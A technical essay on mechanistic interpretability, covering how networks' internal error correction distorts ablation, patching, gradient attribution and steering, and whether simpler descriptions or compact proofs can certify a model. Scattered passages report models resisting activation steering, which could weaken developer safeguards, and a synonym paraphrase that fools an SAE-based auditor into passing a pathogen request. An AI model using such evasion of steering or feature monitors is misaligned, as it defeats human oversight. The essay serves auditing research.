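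A network whose activations are rounded to 16 levels may distinguish more than 16 strengths of a single feature, because a feature's direction usually involves many numbers. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each rounded to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between −4 and 4. The levels are 0.53 apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.15. A feature of strength 10 spread evenly over all the entries adds only 0.16 to each, much less than the distance between levels. But if the rounding errors are independent, they mostly cancel when a later layer adds up the entries, and the feature's reading is off by only 0.15, or 1.5% of its strength.

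*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded activations to between 8 and 2 bits and found that induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, failed suddenly at 3 bits. The estimate at 3 bits was the paper's least certain. A sudden failure suggests that some step in the computation has a threshold, but the threshold could be in the attention that finds the earlier sequence, and the features could still be graded.

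Rounding a model's weights gave a more gradual result. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) compared each SAE feature's activity before and after rounding and found that features deteriorated steadily as the number of bits fell. In Gemma-2-2B with 6-bit weights, 48.7% of the features were degraded, meaning they still correlated with the originals, but less closely, and none counted as damaged. This steady decline does not rule out binary features with a noise margin, even though such features might be expected to survive intact until the errors exceeded the margin. The correlation falls even when only a feature's strength drifts, which would not matter to later layers that ignore strength. Features with different margins would also fail at different points, so the average would decline smoothly.

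A more informative experiment would round the features instead of the individual entries, by setting every active feature to its average strength and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If later layers don't depend on feature strength, this rounding should affect the output much less than equally large changes that switch features on or off. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* already uses a similar procedure to restore the original strengths of selected features in a rounded activation.

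## How internal correction misleads ablation, patching and steering

To find out what a component does, an auditor changes it and measures what happens to the output. If later layers respond to the change, the result includes their response as well as the component's own contribution. The result still correctly measures how much the output depends on the component. If a head adds 2.0 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, then its total effect is 0.6. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the head contributes little, or that the model could also do without the parts that compensate for it.

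### Ablation

Ablating a single component measures its importance only if no other component can do the same job. Suppose components A and B can each detect the same fact, and the model adds 2 logits to the right answer if at least one of them does. In a shared arrangement, A and B both signal to a later neuron, which adds the 2 logits if it receives either signal. In a backup arrangement, A adds the 2 logits itself, and B adds them only if A is missing. The table shows the effect, in logits, that each method would measure.

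| Measurement | Shared | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 2 | 2 |
| Direct effect of A | 0 | 2 |
| Direct effect of B | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A's output in a run without the fact | 2 | 2 |
| Restore B's output in a run without the fact | 2 | 0 |

Ablating A or B alone misses both components in both arrangements. One run gives the direct effects of every component, but these reveal only A in the backup arrangement and neither component in the shared one, where all the influence passes through the later neuron. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct effects also become less reliable further from the output. Restoring B's output also fails to reveal B's role in the backup arrangement, because B was silent in the original run. Gong and colleagues proved that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation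 effect as an irrelevant component. Removing A and B together is the only measurement in the table that reveals B's role in both arrangements.

Joint ablation has revealed such substitutes in trained networks. In the indirect-object task, removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort numbers and studied components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated. Removing them one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. The fair comparison is with the sum of the separate losses, and with at least two components in each group, the joint loss is at most about seven times that sum. Ye reports a 14-fold difference because he compares the joint loss with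 the average single loss.

The main difficulty with joint ablation is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter, such as the name movers. Ranking the other 141 heads then takes only 284 evaluations and gives an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. But the method can't be used without a known starting set. When the researchers extended the test to other mechanisms, the method's scores also had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair.

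Removing many parts at once can also mislead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin for the right name by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the margin while the circuit was intact but lowered it once the circuit was ablated.

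### Patching in both directions

In activation patching, noising removes a signal by putting a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, and denoising restores it by putting the component's normal activation into a corrupted run. In the shared arrangement, A has an effect of 0 with noising and 2 with denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this difference measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, the effect was 0.29 logits with noising and 2.58 with denoising.

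Denoising has the opposite weakness. If the answer depends on both A and B, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. Nine heads that help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name all ranked among the top 26 with noising, but only one did with denoising.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine noising and denoising. They classify connections that matter only under denoising as alternatives (OR gates), those that matter only under noising as jointly necessary (AND gates), and those that matter under both as additive. Running both tests roughly doubles the work and requires comparable cut-offs, since otherwise some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

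Noising and denoising can agree even when later components compensate for the patched one. They always agree if everything after the patched component is linear. For example, if a later component cancels a fixed 70% of a 2.0-logit effect, both methods measure 0.6 logits. Comparing the total effect with the direct effect would reveal this kind of compensation. Agreement also depends on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it contained no repeated name.

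The replacement value also matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, mean and resample ablation each move a component by an amount the researcher did not choose. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. On their scale, the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0, and the two values are doses of 1 and −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which removes the evidence for truth and also pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. If the two values were 3 and 2.8, the dose would be −29.

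### Gradients on a plateau

Patching every component separately often takes too much computation. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, each of which needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output at the normal activation. This assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change.

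On a plateau, this assumption fails. Suppose the output depends on an activation *x* as

*y* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*x* − 0.5))).

At *x* = 0 the slope is about 0.07, so the predicted change for a full step to *x* = 1 is also 0.07. The true change is 0.99.

Testing the full step would correct this estimate but would not show how the output changes between the endpoints. Steps of ¼, ½ and ¾ change the output by 0.07, 0.49 and 0.92, while a straight line between the same endpoints would give 0.25, 0.49 and 0.74. The two curves match at the half step, so testing that step cannot distinguish them. An auditor needs to measure a dose-response curve, using several step sizes, to see that the model suppresses small changes and responds abruptly near the middle.

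A common remedy is to average the slope along the path from one activation to the other, as integrated gradients do. In this example, the average over five evenly spaced points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) predicts a change of 0.99. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a circuit-finding version that averages along a path between the two prompts' input embeddings. In benchmark results from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), components chosen by a single slope scored 0.14 on four arithmetic tasks, against 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients. Higher scores mean that the chosen components preserve more of the model's performance. The two methods scored about the same on subject-verb agreement. A single slope was clearly unreliable on arithmetic, but the scores do not show that plateaus were the cause.

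Averaging does not help if the whole path lies in a flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that a path can also miss the boundary where the output would change. A near-zero result therefore applies only to the chosen pair of activations.

Compensation causes a separate problem for gradients. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2.0 logits and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues counter this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. For attention that has levelled off, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Edin and colleagues change the backward pass itself, for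 example by treating the normalisation factor as fixed. These methods are still approximations, so Kramár and colleagues check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them, and patch random groups of the rest to estimate what the ranking missed.

### Steering

If an auditor steers along a direction and nothing changes, the model may not use that direction, or the push may have stayed within a plateau, in which case a slightly stronger push could change the output abruptly. Practitioners currently choose the strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), and too strong a push degrades the text.

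The response to steering also varies between behaviours. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits. The effects on autonomy and deference grew steadily with steering strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour. For the other two traits, steering only suppressed the model's normal behaviour. Testing at a single strength could therefore lead to very different conclusions. Plateaus do not explain all the difficulties with steering, because they would not produce the steady growth seen for autonomy and deference.

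Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering also has to overcome the cancellation between neighbouring layers. They cite Templeton and colleagues, who needed up to ten times a feature's highest normal strength to steer effectively. In Llama-3.2-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that about 57% of a random vector remained after the next layer. Offsetting that loss would take a vector only 1.8 times as strong. The same loss at each of four layers would leave about 11% and require a ninefold increase, but nobody has shown that steering vectors fade in this way. Patrawala and colleagues propose testing their explanation by steering along directions that the next layer doesn't oppose.

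Models can also counteract steering through the text they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday how-to questions while strengthening an unrelated SAE feature at every token. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted off topic, said it had made a mistake, and started again. This led to a better answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% in the four smaller models. The behaviour was most common at intermediate strengths and never occurred in 7,892 responses without steering.

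To see what triggers these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering it. The model restarted more often than it did under steering (7% to 13.5% of the time, versus 2% to 3%), and more of its restarts improved the answer (about 95%, versus about half). The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, even if the model does not detect the disturbance in its activations.

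Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. When the steered model continued from its own correction, the continuation scored 55 out of 100 for relevance. It scored 30 when the model continued from an equally long on-topic passage written without steering, and 9 with no such passage. The correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or it may engage something inside the model that counteracts the steering.

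Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses. Other features could have compensated for their loss, so the drop may understate their role. The steering effect an auditor measures depends on which part of the response they score. Resistance to steering could protect a model from someone tampering with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that a developer uses as a safeguard.

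### Descriptions of SAE features

Patrawala and colleagues question an assumption auditors often make, that later layers build on the features an SAE finds in one layer's activations. If one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, an SAE trained between them cannot distinguish the features that will be removed from the rest. Some features would then activate on text that has little to do with their labels. Patrawala and colleagues connect this to another result from Templeton and colleagues, in which a language model rated over half of an SAE's active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text.

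The same argument is also a reason to use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can represent a removal as the layer's response to a certain input. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, can represent both the original content and its removal. Patrawala and colleagues cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which transcoder features were more interpretable than SAE features.

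The evidence for this explanation is weak. Patrawala and colleagues measured cancellation but did not test whether layers add tentative features and selectively remove them, or compare the labels of cancelled and lasting features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's later results make selective removal less likely, since most of the cancellation also affected vectors that carried none of the token's content. If a layer shrinks everything by a quarter, the same features remain in the same proportions, so their labels should be no less accurate. Vague labels also have other possible explanations. For example, Quirke and colleagues found that many features have a clear meaning only when strongly active.

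A direct test would sort one SAE's features by how much of each the next layer removes, then check whether the features it removes most have the least accurate labels. Comparing model families would also help. GPT-2 and Phi showed no net cancellation, so if cancellation is the main problem, SAE labels should be more specific in those models. Transcoders may be the better tool, but until someone runs such tests, their advantage is not evidence of rejected features.

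### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning removing them harms that task more than others. They studied six tasks in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

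Consistency is the share of each example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit, and the table gives its median. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses when researchers remove a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

| Parts | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
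| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Individual neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Individual neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. In one comparison of circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the choice of method also mattered more than the choice of task. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

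Redundancy could explain why neuron circuits vary so much. If several neurons can do the same job, the method may select different ones for different examples. Chen and colleagues attribute changes in circuits between runs to OR gates, but Li and Subramani did not test whether redundancy explains the variation they found. The 10% cut-off might also contribute, since each model has at least 229,000 neurons and tiny differences in score can determine which ones make the cut-off. One could test for redundancy by removing neurons that replace each other across examples, first separately and then together. If they are substitutes, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

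Redundancy is less likely to explain the low specificity of the larger parts. Backups could hide some of the damage to a task when its own circuit is removed, but the circuits of different tasks share most of their parts, so removing another task's circuit does similar damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general-purpose work, or that superposition makes tasks use different features within the same block.

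### Checks for a causal claim about a component

1. Report the total effect and the direct effect separately.
2. Remove the component from a normal run and restore it in a corrupted one, using more than one kind of corrupted prompt.
3. Test at least five strengths, and mark the range in which the activation normally falls.
4. Remove the component together with likely substitutes, and compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects and with the damage from removing similar sets of other components.
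5. Confirm gradient rankings by actual patching, including a random sample of low-ranked components.
6. Compare steering directions with control directions of equal length and realistic covariance, and score the beginning and end of each response separately.
7. Repeat the test on new examples and on unrelated tasks.

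## When correction makes a simpler description of the network reliable

Testing one component at a time does not give an auditor a short description that can stand in for the whole network. Error correction could make such a description more reliable. If the network removes small disturbances, it may also keep the gap between its real activations and the description's approximation of them from growing.

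### Matching a network with a simpler model

An abstraction of a network consists of a simple model with a few states and a map τ that assigns each activation to one of those states. If *F* is the network's update and *f* is the simple model's, the abstraction is exact when

τ(*F*(*h*)) = *f*(τ(*h*)).

In other words, running the network and then applying the map τ gives the same state as applying τ and then running the simple model. For the tanh network that tracks parity, τ labels positive hidden states "even" and negative ones "odd", and *f* switches the label whenever the input is 1.

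In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) also require the network and the simple model to agree after an intervention, so changing an activation must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the simple model. This requirement matters in one of their examples, a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three neurons, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and outputs half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify the first two neurons to a single bit that records which input is larger.

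That bit is enough to predict the output of every ordinary run. But suppose an experimenter patches in the first two neurons' values from a run on 9 and 1. The bit stays the same, so the simple model still predicts 5, while the network outputs (8 + 0 + 8)/2 = 8. The output depends on how active the first neuron is, so treating all its positive values as one state discards information the network uses. The simple model would still predict the output correctly after patching if later steps depended only on whether the neuron was active.

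Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, and researchers can score an approximate match in several ways. They often use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange patches for which the network and the simple model give the same output. Because this is an average, it can hide rare failures. A description that is exact on 999 inputs and off by 10 on one has an average error of 0.01 and a maximum error of 10.

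### How errors grow from layer to layer

A description can have a large overall error even when the error in each part is small. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give the example of a room with two air conditioners. They simplify a model of its temperature by ignoring one unit and then the other. With both units at their highest setting, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, measured by KL divergence, but the combined error is 1.52. They show that the combined error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small. They propose a different measure, under which the combined error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps.

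The ordinary distance between activation vectors also avoids this problem, but each layer can stretch or shrink the error it inherits. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the bound

*e*ₗ ≤ *K*ₗ*e*ₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

Here *e*ₗ is the distance between the real activation and the description's version of it after layer *l*, and δₗ is the error the description adds at that layer. *K*ₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between any two inputs. If δ and *K* are the same at every layer and the error starts at zero, the bound after *n* layers is δ(*K*ⁿ − 1)/(*K* − 1), or *n*δ when *K* is 1. The table shows this bound for δ = 0.01.

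| *K* | 10 layers | 30 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 11.8 | 4.1 million |

If the noise margin is ½, a description with *K* = 1.2 loses its guarantee at layer 14. Restoration would help an auditor by keeping the error bounded. With *K* = 0.8, the total error stays below 0.05 however many layers there are, and it would stay within the margin even if the description added an error of almost 0.1 at every layer.

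However, if each layer shrank every difference between activations to 0.8 of its size, two activations that started 1 apart would be 0.001 apart after 30 layers, much less than the permitted error of 0.05. A useful network can therefore have a small *K* only near its valid states, so the auditor also has to show that activations stay there.

Real models seem to both enlarge and reduce errors. In the rounded copy of Qwen3-32B that Chen, Beyer and colleagues studied, later layers counteracted much of the error from earlier layers, but the total error still grew. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture when a model receives translated versions of another model's stored attention data. The loss was lowest when the translation took place at intermediate layers, because errors introduced early had more layers in which to spread and errors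 introduced late had fewer layers left to correct them.

The evidence on replacing MLPs with transcoders is also mixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, warns that small errors in each block can build up and substantially change the picture. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model predicted the same top token as the original model 98.7% of the time. But choosing the top token is a form of rounding, so this agreement could hide considerable differences in the activations.

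### Checking an automaton state by state

A recurrent network whose hidden states have merged into a finite automaton is the best case for an auditor. To prove that the automaton describes the network, one can define a region around each state and check that, for every input symbol, the update sends the whole region into the region of the correct next state. If every check passes, the description holds for sequences of any length, because each step ends in a region already checked.

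Four checks are enough to prove that the tanh parity tracker works on sequences of any length. Testing it on long sequences could not prove this, since a network that works for 10,000 symbols might fail on the next one. A hidden state counts as "even" if its value is at least 0.5 and "odd" if its value is at most −0.5. From any even value, reading a 0 gives at least tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, which is still even, and reading a 1 gives at most −0.76, which is odd. The two checks from odd values are the same with the signs reversed. Every result is at least 0.26 past the boundary, so the proof still holds if noise moves the hidden state by up to 0.26 at every step.

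Van Rossem and Saxe argue that if their extracted automaton is finite and fits a training set containing all sequences up to a certain length, it must be equivalent to the task's own automaton. To extend this argument from the automaton to the network, one would still have to check whole regions of hidden states, because the extraction followed individual states and ignored differences of up to 1%. Each check is harder with 100 units than with one, but the number of checks depends only on the number of states and symbols.

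A system can also have a finite description without having discrete states. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that a bounded system has a finite symbolic model of any chosen precision if any two runs with the same inputs converge. The basic idea is to round the state to a grid at every step and rely on contraction to keep the rounding errors from building up. With *K* = 0.8 and a rounding error of at most 0.01 per step, the total error stays below 0.05.

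But a finite description may still be too long to use. At that precision, a single number between −1 and 1 requires 100 grid points, and 100 such numbers require 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. The theorem also excludes the parity tracker, which must distinguish "even" from "odd" even when the later inputs are the same. An auditor therefore needs a network that erases most differences but preserves the few that matter.

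### Proofs of a model's performance

Researchers working on compact proofs have tried to turn descriptions of transformers into guarantees. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. A proof had to establish a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They reasoned that understanding a model should make this possible with fewer calculations than testing every input.

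Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models worked by attending about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, then copying the number with the most attention. A proof that treated the model's main paths separately needed about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2%.

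The guarantees weakened because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In these models, the matrix that determines attention consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. This matrix is the product of four smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the most harmful way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such structureless errors don't build up.

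Error correction does not automatically solve this. In the worked example of Hänni and colleagues' correction layer, the errors in the readings mostly cancelled because their signs were random. If all 1,000 errors of 0.002 had the same sign, a unit's total would be off by 2, six times the margin. A proof that used only the size of each error could not certify even this layer, which was designed to correct errors. It would also have to use some fact about how the errors combine, such as the randomness of their signs. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases.

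Later work made the method more general but did not remove this obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which Gross co-wrote, derives the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the proofs gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

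Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Adding a penalty for this to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. The reconstruction still preserved less performance in deeper layers, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

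### Fitting one layer's guarantee to the next

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed guaranteed error bounds for the SAEs and transcoders of GPT-2. For each test sentence, they replaced words with synonyms, recorded the resulting activations, and enclosed them in a region. They then proved an upper bound on how far the SAE or transcoder could be from the model anywhere in that region. The bound was larger in later layers. The largest errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the increase was not just a weakness of the proof method.

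The check covers the whole model only if each block's outputs stay inside the region checked for the next block. The automaton proof works because the same condition holds there. The condition fails in GPT-2, where the checked region at layer 6 was about five times too small. Restoration would make the condition easier to meet, because a block that brings nearby activations closer together has a smaller output region. Ladner and Althoff cite *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) for provable guarantees about circuits in vision models, but their own method cannot yet handle whole language models.

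### Interference weights

An auditor who wants to read a model's algorithm from its weights also has to know which connections matter. The auditor can find the effective connection between two features, called a virtual weight, by reading the model's weight matrices along the features' directions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in an Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, that overlapping directions create virtual weights between unrelated features. They call these interference weights. They write that whether auditors can ignore them may be the pivotal question for global analysis, which aims to describe a model on all inputs instead of one at a time. They think studies of alignment can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced.

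A threshold might justify ignoring interference weights when an auditor is studying a network's normal behaviour, but not when the auditor is studying attacks. Suppose a virtual weight is 0.03 and the next layer responds only to readings above 0.5. One feature active at strength 1 has no effect through that weight, but 17 such features with the same sign add up to 0.51. This may almost never happen on ordinary text, yet an attacker could search for an input that makes it happen. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

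Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight to an output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which increases perplexity by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats.

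Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable on average, but their effects vary continuously, so there is no natural cutoff. Helpful and harmful weights also overlap in size, so an auditor cannot simply discard the small ones. The remaining 30% would still contain about 100 million weights, over 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give a shorter description.

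Results from a reconstruction of Olah and colleagues' toy model are more encouraging. *Matryoshka attribution* learned a ranking of the virtual weights that also sorted the interference weights by how helpful they were. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete model. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet tested another approach, which splits a model's weights directly into components, on a model whose true interference is known.

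Interference may also be useful. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange features that often occur together so that their interference strengthens the correct signal. Discarding that interference would remove part of the computation. Filtering weights by how often their features are active together also makes the description depend on the dataset used to count these occasions, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes. The description could therefore omit a connection that matters only in rare situations.

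### What a description by states can miss

If a network has few valid states and wide margins, an auditor can ignore variation within each state, and so most of the detail in the network's activations. But evidence that the network usually shrinks disturbances is not enough to justify this. Suppose a layer halves 99% of disturbances and triples the other 1%. On average it multiplies a disturbance by 0.525, but an attacker who could keep a disturbance within the tripled 1% through ten such layers would enlarge it by a factor of about 59,000. The experiments on plateaus mostly report averages or medians over a sample of directions, so they cannot rule out such an attack.

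Inputs near a boundary between states are another weakness of the simpler description. If each layer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an activation between states, independently of the other layers, about 3% of runs through 30 layers will include at least one. The output can change quickly near a boundary, so an attacker would look for such inputs. An auditor could at least flag these runs as not covered by the description.

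Ladner and Althoff show how a small change in wording can mislead an auditor who relies on features. In their example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen concern "culture" in the biological sense. After a paraphrase with the same meaning, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. Across their tests on GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of only 0.27 between the top 20 features before and after at the worst layer, where 1 means identical. Some of this instability comes from the model, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of these paraphrases.

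Describing the network by discrete states also leaves out any information it stores in the strength of its activations. For the days of the week, seven states would capture which day a prompt refers to but miss the uncertainty that the activation's distance from the centre appears to reflect.

A robust state may also not match any concept that people have a word for, because training can merge inputs that require the same later outputs. There is some evidence that networks have a stable set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features reappeared in all the larger ones, which had up to 131,072. This makes labels more dependable, but a stable feature can still be graded rather than discrete, and people may not be able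 to understand it.

### Training for discreteness

Developers could try to train networks to have more discrete states. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network formed them without being rewarded for it, but only with enough data and small initial weights. In language models, researchers have mostly imposed discrete states. Tamkin and colleagues' results with codebooks suggest that this can greatly reduce performance, since the version with eight codes per attention head did only about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size.

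A network with discrete components can still lack a short description. If 100 components each output one of 1,000 codes, and the residual stream adds these outputs together, the sum can take up to 10³⁰⁰ values. For a short description, later layers would also have to respond in the same way to most of these combinations. The small circuits in Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers come closer to having a short description, although the researchers restricted each feature to two values only after training.

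Another option is to leave the activations continuous and train the network to settle in correct states, much as Huang, Geng and Kolter did with their looped Sudoku network. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining blocks of a language model until their output regions fit inside the regions checked for the next block. Their experiments retrained only GPT-2's SAE. Including the provable error in the SAE's training reduced that error by about 90% at layer 6 and left an average of 13.9 active features, 81% fewer than before. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive the changes in wording.

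Retraining an SAE improves the description but doesn't make the model better at correcting errors, so it reduces δ in the bound and leaves *K* unchanged. If *K* is 1.2, cutting the new error per layer from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the 30-layer total from 11.8 to 1.2. The total still exceeds a margin of ½, but at layer 26 instead of layer 14. Reducing *K* to 0.8 near the valid states would keep the total below 0.05 even if the new error per layer stayed at 0.01.

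Experiments are needed to determine whether developers can achieve this in a language model with acceptable tradeoffs. One could train two models of the same size on the same data, but penalize one of them for amplifying small disturbances around real activations. The comparison should include the loss on ordinary text, the size of the regions that can be certified, and the failure rate on inputs chosen to fall near boundaries. One should also check that the penalty has not simply moved the valid states closer together.
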